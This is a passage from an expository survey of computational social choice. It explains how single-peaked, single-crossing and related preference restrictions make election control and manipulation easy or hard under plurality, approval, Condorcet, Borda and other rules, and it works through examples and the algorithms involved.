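If no h qualifies, or if a standing candidate lies between i and j, then f(i, j) is infinite. The starting values are f(0, j) = cost(j), unless a standing candidate lies between 0 and j, in which case f(0, j) is also infinite. If i is p's left neighbour, the minimum cost of dealing with the left side is f(i, p). The program does the same on the right and checks whether the two costs add up to at most k.

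The recurrence is correct because, by the lemma, three consecutive running candidates h, i and j determine i's score exactly, and no later choice can change it. The program therefore doesn't need to store anything about the candidates to the left of h except how many additions were needed there.

Suppose that b, p and d are standing in the 20-voter election, and that the chair may add a or c. With only the three standing, b and p have 7 votes each and d has 6, so p does not win alone. Take b and d as p's neighbours. Then p has 7 points and T is 6. Writing z for the dummy, the values on the left are:

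| Value | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f(z, a) | 1 | the chair has to add a |
| f(z, b) | 0 | b is already standing |
| f(a, b) | 1 | a would have 4 points, which is within the limit |
| f(b, p) | 1 | without a, b has 7 points, which is too many; with a, b has 3 |

On the right, d has 6 points, so no addition is needed there. The total is therefore one addition, and adding a makes p win with 7 points to d's 6. The other possible pair of neighbours is b and c. With them, p has only 5 points, so T is 4, and the chair has no other candidate who could lower d's score from 6. The correct addition is therefore a, the candidate furthest from d, even though d is p's strongest opponent once a is in the race.

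Faliszewski and colleagues say only that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but we can count its steps. A table of all the values of s has at most m³ entries, each of which takes one pass through the n voters. There are at most m² pairs of neighbours for p, and for each pair the program computes at most m² values of f, comparing up to m options for each value. The total is on the order of nm³ + m⁵. With 100 candidates and 1,000 voters, this is about 11 billion simple operations, which a computer can handle easily, whereas trying every subset of the other 99 candidates would mean checking about 6 × 10^29 subsets.

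A chair who wants to help or hurt one of ten candidates has only 512 subsets of the other nine to test, whatever the votes look like. NP-hardness therefore gives little protection against candidate control in elections with few candidates. The algorithms matter when there are many options, such as when a meeting must choose among dozens of proposals.

### Stopping a candidate from winning

Destructive control by adding candidates is much simpler, because the chair never needs to add more than three. Suppose a larger set of additions stops the target t from winning alone. Then some other candidate x in the enlarged election has at least as many points as t. The chair can then drop every added candidate except x and t's nearest neighbours. By the lemma, t's score does not change, since t keeps the same neighbours. The score of x cannot fall, because x has no new competitors. So t still fails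 to win alone with at most three additions.

The chair can therefore test every set of up to three candidates, or up to k if k is smaller. With a pool of 50 there are 20,876 such sets. (The algorithm as printed in the paper tests sets of three even when k is 1 or 2, which would allow too many additions, but the proof works equally well with the lower limit.)

Three additions are sometimes necessary. Suppose the axis is u, t, v, w, x, y, and that t, w and y are already standing. Four voters rank t first, one ranks u first and one ranks v first, and these last two both rank t second. Another four rank x first, and two of them rank w second while the other two rank y second. Initially t has 6 votes, and w and y have 2 each. Adding u and v takes one vote each from t, and adding x gives x the four votes that were split between w and y. With all three added, t and x tie on 4 votes, but with any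 two or fewer, t still wins alone.

For destructive control by deleting candidates, the algorithm considers each rival x of t in turn. It tries every block of neighbours around x that does not include t, and checks whether deleting the block gives x at least as many points as t. Deleting anyone else is unnecessary, because it would leave x's score unchanged and could only help t.

### What the proofs assume

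If some ballots do not fit the axis, the lemma can fail. The following electorate has the same first choices as before, but the four supporters of a now rank p above b, although b lies between a and p on the axis:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a > p > b > c > d |
| 3 | b > a > p > c > d |
| 5 | p > c > b > d > a |
| 2 | c > d > p > b > a |
| 6 | d > c > p > b > a |

Deleting a now sends four votes past b to p, who wins with 9. A chair who ran the deletion algorithm with k = 1 without first checking the axis would miss this, because the algorithm never considers deleting only a, which is neither next to p nor ahead of p. Deleting b raises a to 7 votes, deleting c raises d to 8, and deleting d raises c to 8, so the algorithm would report that control is impossible.

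When the deletion algorithm answers "yes", it is correct for any electorate, because it counts the votes and confirms that p leads alone before accepting a plan. A chair whose electorate is not single-peaked can therefore still run it and may find a plan that works. The program for adding candidates computes scores from the lemma instead of a full count, so in such an electorate the chair would have to recount the votes before trusting its answer. Without single-peakedness, the chair has no guarantee of success, and for destructive control by deleting candidates, Bui and colleagues proved that even an approximation with a guaranteed ratio is impossible unless P = NP.

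The lemma also depends on plurality, which counts only first choices. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2014) uses the same kind of argument to extend it to t-approval, where a candidate's score depends on the t nearest running candidates on each side. If a voter prefers a candidate beyond these neighbours to c, the voter also prefers all t neighbours on that side to c, so c gets no point from this voter whether or not the more distant candidate runs. The number of possible neighbourhoods grows roughly as m^t on each side, so the method takes polynomial time only when t is fixed.

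The model also assumes that supporters of a deleted candidate vote for their next choice. If b's three supporters stay home when b withdraws, p remains on 5 votes and d still wins with 6. And the chair has to know how voters would rank people who have not yet entered the race, a stronger requirement than knowing how they rank those on the ballot.

The chair must also see all the candidates before deciding about any of them. *The Complexity of Controlling Candidate-Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) studies a chair who must make a final decision about each candidate before seeing the next. It shows that the problem can then be PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete, but it also gives polynomial-time algorithms for plurality in this setting.

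### How the result was received and extended

Elkind and colleagues note that researchers count polynomial-time algorithms, which are usually welcome, as negative results here because they show that a barrier to interference may disappear. They describe *The Shield that Never Was* as the first systematic study of manipulation and control in single-peaked elections, and report that much research has followed.

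A referee for the 2009 conference asked why an electorate with single-peaked votes would use anything other than median voting, which elects the middle voter's favourite and gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. Faliszewski and colleagues replied that voting rules are usually fixed in advance, and that protection against misreporting does not imply protection against control.

Both points seem right, though the 20-voter election shows that the referee's suggestion has some merit. The two middle voters both rank p first, and p beats every other candidate head-to-head. Median voting would elect p whichever other candidates ran, so the spoiler c could not change the result. Median voting would not help against a chair who can persuade p to withdraw.

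A more serious limitation is that few real electorates are exactly single-peaked. The 2009 paper calls single-peakedness a "widely studied but extreme model". *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011), written by three of the same four authors, says that "real-world electorates are not truly single-peaked" and that there are usually some mavericks, whose ballots do not fit the axis. The theorem by itself therefore removes the protection from only a small share of real elections.

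*Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* adapts the dynamic program to count all the sets of added or deleted candidates that make p win, instead of finding just one. A forecaster who knows the votes but not who will run can use this count to estimate p's chances. In the 20-voter election, p has 16 possible sets of opponents and wins outright against 10 of them. If each of the other four candidates tossed a coin to decide whether to run, p would have a 62.5% chance of winning outright. Under plurality, this count takes polynomial time for single-peaked votes, but for unrestricted votes it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

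Other preference restrictions give mixed results. Elkind and colleagues report that Magiera and Faliszewski found polynomial-time algorithms for candidate control under plurality when the votes are single-crossing, which means the voters can be ordered so that the preference between any two candidates switches at most once. In this order, the voters who rank a given candidate first are always consecutive, because if a voter between two supporters of x ranked y first, the preference between x and y would switch twice.

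But the same problems remain NP-hard for group-separable votes. In these, any set of two or more candidates can be split into two groups so that every voter ranks one whole group above the other, though voters may differ on which group comes first. Group-separable votes rule out majority cycles, just as single-peaked and single-crossing votes do, so the absence of cycles is not enough to make candidate control easy under plurality.

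## Computing voter control exactly in single-peaked approval and Condorcet elections

Candidate control under approval and Condorcet voting is not hard even when votes are unrestricted. The NP-hardness results for these rules concern a chair who adds, deletes or partitions voters to make p win, and single-peaked votes remove most of that hardness too. This requires a different argument from the one for candidate control under plurality, which relies on a candidate's score depending only on its nearest running neighbours, because here the candidates are fixed and the electorate changes.

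Faliszewski and colleagues proved that when ballots are single-peaked under approval voting, the chair can solve both the problem of adding voters and the problem of deleting voters to make a preferred candidate p win in polynomial time. Under Condorcet voting, the chair's problem reduces to counting the voters on each side of p.

### Adding approval voters

As in the hardness proof, different voters help p against different rivals. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe illustrate this in *The Complexity of Manipulative Actions in Single-Peaked Societies* with an axis that includes C, B, A, p, a, b, c in that order. One kind of voter approves everyone from C to a, which helps p against b and c. Another approves everyone from p to c, which helps p against C, B and A. Neither ballot is better for p against every rival, and a large pool may involve a great many such choices.

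The algorithm of Faliszewski and colleagues first discards every unregistered voter who does not approve p, since such a voter can only help p's rivals. Each remaining voter approves an unbroken block of the axis that includes p, so adding a voter who approves a distant rival also adds an approval for every rival between that one and p.

This means that the chair can ignore many rivals. Those with fewer approvals than p can never catch up, because p gains an approval from every added voter. To the right of p, the first "dangerous" rival is the nearest one with at least as many approvals as p. The next is the nearest one further right with strictly more approvals than the first, and so on. If p has 2 approvals and the candidates to its right have 1, 3, 2, 3 and 5, the dangerous ones are the nearer candidate with 3 and the one with 5. Once p has more approvals than these two, it also has more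 than the others to its right.

The algorithm deals with the dangerous rivals on the right from nearest to farthest. For each such rival x, it

- lists the unused voters whose blocks stop before x,
- adds them one at a time, starting with those whose blocks reach least far to the left, until p is ahead of x, and
- reports that control is impossible if the list runs out or the additions exceed k.

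It then does the same on the left.

In an example with the axis l, p, r, candidates l and r have 3 approvals each and p has 2. The pool contains one voter who approves only p, two who approve l and p, and two who approve p and r. The nearest dangerous rival on the right is r, and p must gain two more approvals than r gains to get ahead. Three voters in the pool do not approve r. The algorithm adds the {p} voter first, because that ballot gives nothing to l, and then one of the {l, p} voters. Now l is tied with p, so the algorithm adds a voter who does not approve l.

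| Step | l | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Add {p} | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Add {l, p} | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Add {p, r} | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Candidate p wins with three additions. Two are not enough, because p must gain two approvals on each rival and only one voter in the pool helps against both. A chair who starts by adding both {l, p} voters also gets p ahead of r, but l then leads p by 5 to 4. Overtaking l takes two more voters, for a total of four, so with a limit of three the chair would wrongly conclude that p cannot win.

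### Why the greedy choices are safe

Suppose some set of at most k added voters makes p the sole winner, and let x be the nearest dangerous rival on the right. Candidate p gains on x only through voters whose blocks stop before x, so the successful set must contain at least as many of them as the algorithm adds. If the algorithm adds a voter v who is not in the successful set, that set must contain a voter w from the same list whom the algorithm does not add.

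Replacing w with v leaves p's total unchanged. Neither voter approves x or anyone beyond x, so those candidates' totals also stay the same. Candidates between p and x may gain an approval, but they are already behind p and cannot catch up. To the left of p, v's block reaches no farther than w's, so no rival there gains an approval. The new set is therefore the same size and still makes p win. By repeating the swap, we can turn any successful set into one that includes all the algorithm's choices. These choices do not depend on k, so the algorithm also finds the smallest number of additions that works.

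The argument relies on taking the nearest rival first. Suppose the axis is l, p, a, b, with 0, 2, 2 and 3 approvals, and the pool contains one {l, p} voter and two {p, a} voters. If the chair starts with b, all three voters help against b, and the chair adds the two {p, a} voters because they reach least far to the left. Candidate a then ties with p at 4, so the chair needs the {l, p} voter as well. If the chair starts with a, it adds the {l, p} voter, the only one who helps against a, and then one {p, a} voter to overtake b, for a total of two additions instead of three.

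The order in which the algorithm adds voters against a given rival on the left no longer matters, because p is already ahead of everyone on the right and gains from every further addition. A new voter who also approves candidates on the right therefore does no harm.

Each addition requires at most one pass through the pool and an update of the totals, so even large elections take little time. Faliszewski and colleagues show that the method remains polynomial when the input lists each distinct ballot once, with the number of voters who cast it. With ten candidates, at most 30 different blocks include p, so a pool of a million voters reduces to at most 30 counts. The method also works in the nonunique-winner model, where p needs only to tie for first, so a rival is dangerous only if it has strictly more approvals than p.

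Faliszewski and colleagues require every ballot to fit the axis, but their argument only requires this of p's supporters in the pool of unregistered voters. Registered voters affect the algorithm only through the approval totals, so their ballots can follow any pattern. So can the ballots of the unregistered voters whom the algorithm discards. A party whose supporters judge candidates from left to right can therefore compute the smallest successful turnout drive even if the other voters' ballots follow no pattern.

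### Deleting approval voters

A chair who deletes voters gains nothing by deleting p's supporters, because each such deletion takes one approval from p and at most one from any rival. Every other voter approves a block of candidates entirely to the left or entirely to the right of p, so the chair can solve the two sides separately and add up the deletions.

On the right, the algorithm again finds the nearest rival x with at least as many approvals as p. It deletes voters who approve x until x falls behind, starting with those whose blocks reach farthest to the right. Any candidates between p and x are already behind, so it doesn't matter how many approvals they lose. Deleting a voter whose block reaches farther right removes approvals from more of the remaining rivals. The algorithm then repeats with the nearest rival that still has at least as many approvals as p.

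The algorithm for deleting voters cannot skip as many rivals as the algorithm for adding voters. If adding voters puts p ahead of a rival, p is also ahead of any farther rival that started with no more approvals. Deleting voters does not guarantee this, because the deleted voters may have approved the nearer rival but not the farther one, which then keeps all its approvals.

Suppose three voters approve only p, and five others approve {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {b, c} and {c}, on the axis p, a, b, c. All four candidates have 3 approvals. The algorithm starts with a and, among the voters who approve a, deletes the one whose block reaches farthest along the axis. This is the {a, b, c} voter, and deleting it leaves every rival with 2 approvals. Deleting the {a} voter would also put a below p, but b and c would still be tied with p, so the chair would need a second deletion.

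As in the hardness proof, the chair must solve a covering problem by choosing voters whose approvals together cover every dangerous rival enough times. But with single-peaked preferences, each voter covers an unbroken stretch of a line, so a greedy algorithm solves the problem exactly.

### Condorcet voting and the median voter

For Condorcet voting, the chair needs to know only which side of p each voter's favourite is on. Let L be the number of voters whose favourite is to the left of p, P the number who rank p first, and R the number whose favourite is to the right. Since the middle voter's favourite beats everyone, as we saw, p wins exactly when L and R are each less than half of the electorate. Both conditions hold exactly when

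P > |L − R|.

Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015; conference version 2010) state this in terms of the median voter in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*. With an even number of voters, both middle voters must rank p first.

Suppose nine voters have favourites to the left of p, two rank p first and four have favourites to the right. The difference between the sides is 5 and P is 2, so p loses. Each added voter who ranks p first raises P by one, and each added voter from the right reduces the difference by one, so the chair needs four voters in any mix of the two kinds. If the pool contains one voter who ranks p first and six from the right, the chair can add the first voter and any three of the six. The numbers become 9, 3 and 7, and the tenth of the 19 voters ranks p first.

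Brandt and colleagues' algorithm first adds the voters who rank p first, then adds voters from the side with fewer voters. Those voters may rank p well below their favourite, whereas under approval voting the chair would have no use for an unregistered voter who does not approve p. If the right has fewer voters, someone at its far end helps p as much as a moderate does, because both prefer p to everyone on the left. Once the sides are equal, further voters from either side push the median away from p. If nobody in the electorate or the pool ranks p first, control is impossible.

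To help p by deleting voters, the chair removes them from the larger side. In the same election, deleting any four of the nine voters on the left leaves five on the left, two who rank p first and four on the right. The median voter, the sixth of 11, then ranks p first. With only three deletions, p would tie with its left neighbour. If no registered voter ranks p first, deletions cannot make p the Condorcet winner.

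Because only three totals matter, we can also count the successful sets of voters. In the example, the seven unregistered voters can form 128 groups, and p wins with 64 of them. If each of the seven tossed a coin to decide whether to vote, p would have a 50% chance of winning. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* gives polynomial-time algorithms for such counts under Condorcet voting when the votes are single-peaked, but has no result for single-peaked approval ballots.

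With an odd number of single-peaked voters, Condorcet voting is the same as the median voting that the 2009 referee recommended, and the chair can solve the control problem with only a few subtractions. But when votes are unrestricted, some voter-control problems under Condorcet voting are hard even to approximate.

### Other rules that follow the median

Brandt and colleagues extend the method to rules that elect exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever the votes are single-peaked. A weak Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats or ties every rival in a head-to-head vote. If the number of voters is even, the weak Condorcet winners are all the candidates from one middle voter's favourite to the other's. The test for p becomes P ≥ |L − R|, and the chair can again work out by counting which voters to add or delete.

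Their list of such rules includes

- Llull, which gives a candidate a point for every rival it beats or ties with head-to-head,
- maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best,
- Young, which elects whoever can become a weak Condorcet winner after the fewest deletions of voters, and
- Kemeny, which finds the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs and elects the candidate at the top.

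It also includes the Schwartz and Fishburn rules, two variants of Nanson's rule, and the versions of Black's and Dodgson's rules that use weak Condorcet winners.

Whether the theorem covers a rule can depend on how the rule treats ties. Suppose one voter ranks b > a > c and another ranks c > b > a, which fits the axis a, b, c. Both b and c are weak Condorcet winners. Under Llull, b and c get two points each and both win. Under the version of Copeland that gives half a point for a tie, b gets 1.5 points and c only 1, so b wins alone. The theorem doesn't cover that version of Copeland or the original rules of Black, Dodgson and Nanson. This doesn't make control hard under those rules, because with an odd number of single-peaked voters they all elect the median voter's favourite anyway. Control can stay hard under a rule that doesn't follow the median, such as Borda. Yang proved in *On the Complexity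 of Borda Control in Single-Peaked Elections* that control by adding or deleting voters remains NP-hard under that rule.

Under Kemeny, Young and the weak version of Dodgson, it is already NP-hard to determine whether p has won an unrestricted election. Part of the chair's difficulty comes from this problem, since a chair who may add zero voters faces exactly the same question. This kind of hardness is poor protection against control because the official who counts the votes faces it too. With single-peaked votes, finding the winner and controlling the election by adding or deleting voters both take polynomial time.

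### Partitioning the voters

Partition is harder to analyse because the chair has to plan two first-round elections at once. It can also defeat a median candidate without adding or removing anyone. Take the axis a, b, p and five voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a > b > p |
| 1 | b > a > p |
| 2 | p > b > a |

The middle voter's favourite is b, who beats both a and p by three votes to two. The chair puts one a > b > p voter in a group with the b > a > p voter, where a and b tie, so there is no Condorcet winner and nobody advances. In the other group, p beats both a and b by two votes to one. Candidate p is the only finalist and wins.

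One hundred voters can be split into two groups in about 6 × 10^29 ways. Brandt and colleagues avoid searching all these partitions by sorting them into classes. For p to win under Condorcet voting, p must win one group, and the other must produce no winner, p again, or a candidate c whom p beats in the full electorate. For each possible c, the algorithm divides the axis into five regions: p, c, the stretch between them, and the stretches beyond each. Whether p or c wins a group depends only on how many voters from each region are in it, so the algorithm can check just one partition for each combination of counts. If the 100 voters are spread evenly over the five regions, there are 21^5 combinations, or about four million.

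The other group has no winner only if it has an even number of voters and its two middle voters have different favourites. Whether this happens depends on which voters the chair takes from a region. If both middle voters fall in the same region, the algorithm tries each pair of candidates there and checks whether the region has enough voters on both sides for the middle voters to have those two favourites.

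For rules that elect the weak Condorcet winners, several candidates from each group may advance. The algorithm tries every possible choice of the first and last candidate on the axis among each group's winners, which gives four candidates and up to nine regions. Brandt and colleagues' bounds on the loops multiply to about m⁴n⁷ combinations for m candidates and n voters, or 10^18 with ten candidates and 100 voters. Many of those combinations cannot occur, but a polynomial-time bound is still a weaker guarantee of practicality here than for adding or deleting voters, where the chair could do the calculations by hand.

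The partition results hold for Condorcet voting and all the rules listed above, in both winner models and whether candidates who tie in the first round are eliminated or promoted. They do not cover approval voting, for which partition of voters is also NP-hard in general. Brandt and colleagues observe that any control problem solvable in polynomial time for unrestricted votes is also solvable in polynomial time for single-peaked votes. So for Condorcet voting with single-peaked votes, every type of control in the table of classic results is either impossible or easy for the chair to plan. Brandt and colleagues also prove that for every rule and standard type of control, including partition, the chair does not need to be given the axis.

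### Ordering the voters instead of the candidates

Magiera and Faliszewski showed that when votes are single-crossing, control by adding or deleting voters is computationally easy under Condorcet and approval voting, as it is under plurality. Their algorithms use an ordering of the voters rather than an axis of candidates.

Little changes under Condorcet voting, because the winner again depends on the middle of the line. L and R are now the numbers of voters before and after those who rank p first, and the chair adds or deletes voters as before.

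Under plurality, the algorithm for adding candidates uses the fact that each candidate's supporters form an unbroken stretch of the line. It first tries every pair of new candidates who could take votes from p, one at each end of p's stretch, and each pair fixes p's score. It then moves along the line, using dynamic programming to find the lowest score to which the chair can hold the strongest rival for each number of additions. The same algorithm handles deleting candidates, because the chair can start with p alone and add back all but at most k of the others. If destructive control by adding candidates is possible, three additions are enough, as with single-peaked votes.

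Approval ballots have no standard notion of single-crossing. Magiera and Faliszewski use the condition that the voters can be lined up so that each candidate's supporters stand next to each other. This is the condition for single-peaked approval ballots with voters and candidates swapped. Approval ballots derived from single-crossing rankings can violate it. For example, the rankings a > b > c, c > a > b and c > b > a are single-crossing in that order. If each voter approves their top two, each candidate is approved by a different pair of voters. All three pairs would have to be neighbours, but a line of three voters has only two neighbouring pairs.

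When the condition holds, the chair can delete voters with another greedy algorithm. The algorithm sets aside p's supporters, takes the rival whose stretch of supporters ends first, and deletes voters from the end of that stretch until the rival falls behind p. Voters near the end are the best to delete because they are the most likely to approve rivals whose stretches end later. To add voters, the chair can first add everyone in the pool who approves p and then remove enough of them to meet the limit, which turns the task into a deletion problem.

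Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences do not always lead to the same complexity. In *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Bulteau, Chen and colleagues, 2014), a chair cannot add voters one at a time. Each voter brings a bundle of others, as when a television advertisement draws a whole group to the polls, including some of p's opponents. With bundles, adding voters is NP-hard even under plurality, where it is otherwise trivial. The problem stays hard when the votes are single-peaked but can be solved in polynomial time when they are single-crossing. A likely reason is that single-crossing preferences order the voters, which can put the bundles in order too, while single-peaked preferences order only the candidates.

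## Rules and ballot types for which single-peakedness does not remove hardness

Single-peaked votes make voter control easy under approval and Condorcet voting. But control by adding or deleting voters stays NP-hard under Borda, because each place in the ranking earns a different number of points. Manipulation by voters also stays hard under several rules, mostly when some votes carry more weight than others.

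### Borda control

Yang's proof again reduces from Exact Cover by Three-Sets, in which k subsets must cover each of 3k elements exactly once. For each element x, the election has two rivals of p, Lx, which is x places to the left of p on the axis, and Rx, which is x places to the right.

Each subset has an unregistered voter who ranks p first, then the pair L1 and R1, then L2 and R2, and so on outwards. The ballot stays single-peaked whichever member of each pair comes first, so it can record any subset. Rx comes before Lx if x is in the subset, and after it otherwise. With three elements, the ballot for {1, 3} would be p > R1 > L1 > L2 > R2 > R3 > L3.

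Adding this voter improves p's score relative to Rx by 2x points if x is not in the voter's subset, and by 2x − 1 if it is. Among the registered voters, Rx leads p by 2kx − 1 points, and the rivals on the left trail p. If the chair adds k voters and x is in exactly one of their subsets, p gains 2kx − 1 points on Rx and ties it. If x is in two of the subsets, p finishes one point behind. Adding fewer than k voters never lets p catch Rx. So p can tie for first place only if the chair adds k voters whose subsets do not overlap, and those subsets then contain all 3k elements. A small change to one registered ballot adapts the proof to the unique-winner model.

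Yang's proof of this hardness uses elections with 6k + 1 candidates, a number that grows with the covering problem. For any fixed number of candidates, the chair can solve the problem in polynomial time. With five candidates, for example, only 16 rankings fit the axis, so the chair just has to decide how many voters with each ranking to add. Yang left open whether adding or deleting candidates is also hard under Borda when votes are single-peaked.

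All four problems become easy if every single-peaked ballot is reversed. Yang calls the reversed votes single-dived. They might arise if residents along a road rank sites for a rubbish dump from farthest to nearest. Yang proved that with single-dived votes, one of the two candidates at the ends of the axis is always a Borda winner. For p to win alone, p must therefore be at one end, and the chair only has to get p ahead of the candidate at the other end.

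### Control under t-approval and t-veto

Under t-approval, a single-peaked voter approves a block of exactly t candidates, so the greedy algorithms for approval voting still work. They also work for voter control under t-veto, where the blocks are longer. Under t-veto, a voter's bottom t candidates all come from the two ends of the axis, so nobody vetoes a candidate with at least t others on each side. With 2t + 2 or more candidates, at least two are in this position and tie for first, so there is no sole winner. A chair who can add or delete candidates therefore only has to test final sets of at most 2t + 1 candidates, which takes polynomial time when t is fixed.

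Yang and Guo (2013), in *The Control Complexity of r-Approval*, allowed ballots with several peaks to find the point at which hardness returns. A ballot has at most two peaks if the axis can be cut into two parts so that the ballot is single-peaked on each. People choosing a date for an event might vote this way if each has two convenient dates and prefers days close to either. The table gives the smallest t at which making p win becomes NP-complete. The weighted thresholds, for elections in which votes can have different weights, come from *Weighted Electoral Control* (2013).

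| Ballots | Adding voters | Deleting voters |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, weighted | 3 | 2 |
| Unrestricted, unweighted | 4 | 3 |
| At most three peaks, unweighted | 4 | 3 |
| At most two peaks, unweighted | hard only if t can grow with the election | 3 |
| Single-peaked, unweighted | never | never |

Candidate control is more fragile. With two peaks, adding or deleting candidates is NP-complete even under plurality.

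### Weighted manipulation and the Partition problem

In the manipulation problems below, a group of voters who know all the other votes want p to win or tie for first. When preferences are single-peaked on an axis, these voters may cast only ballots that fit the axis. Walsh showed in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation* (2007) that manipulation can stay hard under this restriction for single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot. The result holds for three or more candidates if votes have weights, as when shareholders get one vote per share.

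A small company election shows where the difficulty comes from. The axis is x, y, p, and the honest shareholders vote as follows:

| Shares | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | x > y > p |
| 59 | y > p > x |
| 40 | p > y > x |

Five manipulators hold 14, 10, 8, 6 and 2 shares. If they all rank p first, p has 80 votes, but x goes out and its 40 votes pass to y, who wins by 99 to 80. The manipulators need y to go out first, so p and x must each get more than 59 votes. Without the manipulators, p and x have 40 votes each, so the manipulators must give exactly 20 of their 40 shares to each. The holders of 14 and 6 can rank p first while the other three rank x first. Then y goes out, and p beats x by 119 to 60.

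Partition is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. We can turn any instance into a single-peaked election with weighted voters by doubling the numbers to prevent ties, using them as the manipulators' weights, and scaling the other votes to match. Single-peakedness does not remove the hardness because the hardness comes from the weights, not the rankings.

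If each manipulator had one vote, they would divide into two equal groups. Walsh (2011) notes that manipulating single transferable vote without weights takes polynomial time when the number of candidates is bounded. Even with weights, Partition is hard only when the numbers are very large. Otherwise, a program can list every total that some group of holdings adds up to. For 1,000 shareholders with a million shares between them, this takes about half a billion simple steps. Hardness based on Partition is therefore weak protection in most real weighted elections.

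### When more candidates make manipulation easier

When votes are unrestricted, weighted manipulation under 3-veto is easy with three or four candidates and NP-complete with five or more. Faliszewski and colleagues found that when votes are single-peaked, the problem is hard only with five candidates.

| Candidates | Each voter approves | Weighted manipulation on an axis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | nobody | easy, because everyone ties |
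| 4 | 1 | easy, because every manipulator should rank p first |
| 5 | 2 | NP-complete |
| 6 | 3 | easy |
| 7 or more | more than half | easy |

For five candidates, take the axis c, a, p, b, d. One honest voter of weight K approves c and a, and another of weight K approves b and d. The manipulators have a total weight of 2K. Each of them who approves p must also approve a or b, because the two approved candidates must be neighbours on the axis. Candidate p can reach at most 2K, and a and b already have K each, so p can win only if the manipulators divide their weight equally between a and b, which is again the Partition problem.

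With seven or more candidates, every block of approvals includes the middle of the axis, so a candidate there gets a point from every voter, and p can win only if no honest voter has vetoed p. With six, if p is in the right half, every manipulator should approve the three rightmost candidates. No candidate to the right of p can overtake p, because any block of three that includes that candidate also includes p. Faliszewski and colleagues use this case to warn that a problem hard for five candidates need not be hard for six. The argument that one could add a dummy candidate, which authors sometimes rely on, fails here.

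They also determined the complexity of weighted manipulation under single-peaked preferences for every three-candidate rule that gives α points for first place, β for second and none for last. The problem is NP-complete if α > 2β > 0 and solvable in polynomial time otherwise. For example, it is solvable in polynomial time for Borda, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points, but NP-complete for the rule that gives 3, 1 and 0.

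To see why the limit is 2β, suppose p stands between a and b. Every voter who ranks a or b first ranks p second, which gives p β points and the two rivals a total of α. If α is at most 2β, the rivals cannot both be ahead of p, so the manipulators rank p first and give last place to whichever rival is ahead. If α is larger, both rivals can be ahead, and the manipulators have to balance the weight of their second-place votes between the two.

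Weighted manipulation of Borda becomes hard with four candidates, even when votes are single-peaked. Brandt and colleagues extended the classification to point-scoring rules for any number of candidates. Without weights, Borda manipulation by two manipulators is NP-hard for unrestricted votes but solvable in polynomial time for single-peaked ones. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025) describes the general problem on an axis as open for over a decade.

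### Ballots that rank only the top candidates

Many elections let voters rank only some of the candidates. Menon and Larson (2015), in *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery*, proved that allowing such ballots can make an easy problem hard again. For every three-candidate scoring rule not equivalent to plurality or veto, weighted manipulation with single-peaked preferences is NP-complete if voters may leave candidates out and a ballot naming only one candidate gives that candidate the points for second place.

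Take a rule that gives 3, 2 and 0 points, and the axis p, a, b. With complete ballots the manipulators have nothing to work out, because p > a > b is the only ranking with p first that fits. Short ballots give them a second option:

| Ballot | p | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| p > a > b | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| p only | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Per unit of weight, the complete ballot gains p one point on a and three on b, while the short one gains two on each. Suppose p trails a by 3K points and b by 5K, and the manipulators have total weight 2K. To catch a, they need at least K of that weight on short ballots, and to catch b, they need at least K on complete ones, so they must again divide their weight exactly in half.

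Menon and Larson call the outcome "win-win" because voters gain flexibility and the election is better protected. But this protection also depends on weights large enough to make Partition hard.

Yang showed that controlling a Borda election by adding or deleting voters or candidates takes polynomial time when preferences are single-peaked and each voter ranks only a fixed number t of candidates. This is because a candidate's score then depends on at most t − 1 neighbours on each side of it along the axis. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) proves that when votes are unrestricted, control by adding candidates is NP-hard even if each voter ranks only two candidates.

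Yang's polynomial bounds can be far too large to be useful. With ten candidates, 100 voters and three names per ballot, the bound for deleting voters is more than 10^29 steps.

### Four definitions of single-peaked votes with ties

A voter who leaves out several candidates in effect ties them for last place, and researchers disagree about when such a ballot is single-peaked. *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2016) compares four definitions. The examples use the axis a, b, c, d, e, with ~ for a tie.

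| Definition | Permitted ties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | only between two candidates on opposite sides of the favourite | c > b ~ d > a ~ e |
| Single-plateaued | also among neighbouring favourites | b ~ c > d > a > e |
| With outside options | also among all the candidates outside a block around the favourite, tied for last | b > c > a ~ d ~ e |
| Possibly single-peaked | any that can be broken to give a single-peaked ranking | d ~ e > b ~ c > a |

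Menon and Larson's ballots fit the third definition. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that under the first two definitions, weighted manipulation of scoring rules is no harder than it is for single-peaked votes without ties. The example above shows why. A ballot that names only p ties a and b, which are both to the right of p, and neither definition allows this. The manipulators can therefore cast only the complete ballot, so they cannot divide their weight between different ballots.

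However, the first two definitions exclude many ordinary ballots. A voter who ranks only two of seven candidates ties the other five for last, but the standard definition never lets more than two candidates tie. The looser definitions and their hardness results are therefore more realistic for elections with such ballots.

The looser definitions also allow majority cycles. Suppose the axis is a, b, c, and four voters name only a, three rank b > c > a, and two name only c. Among voters who express a preference, a beats b by 4 to 3, b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. The median methods for Condorcet voting therefore do not carry over directly to short ballots.

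### Counting successful control actions

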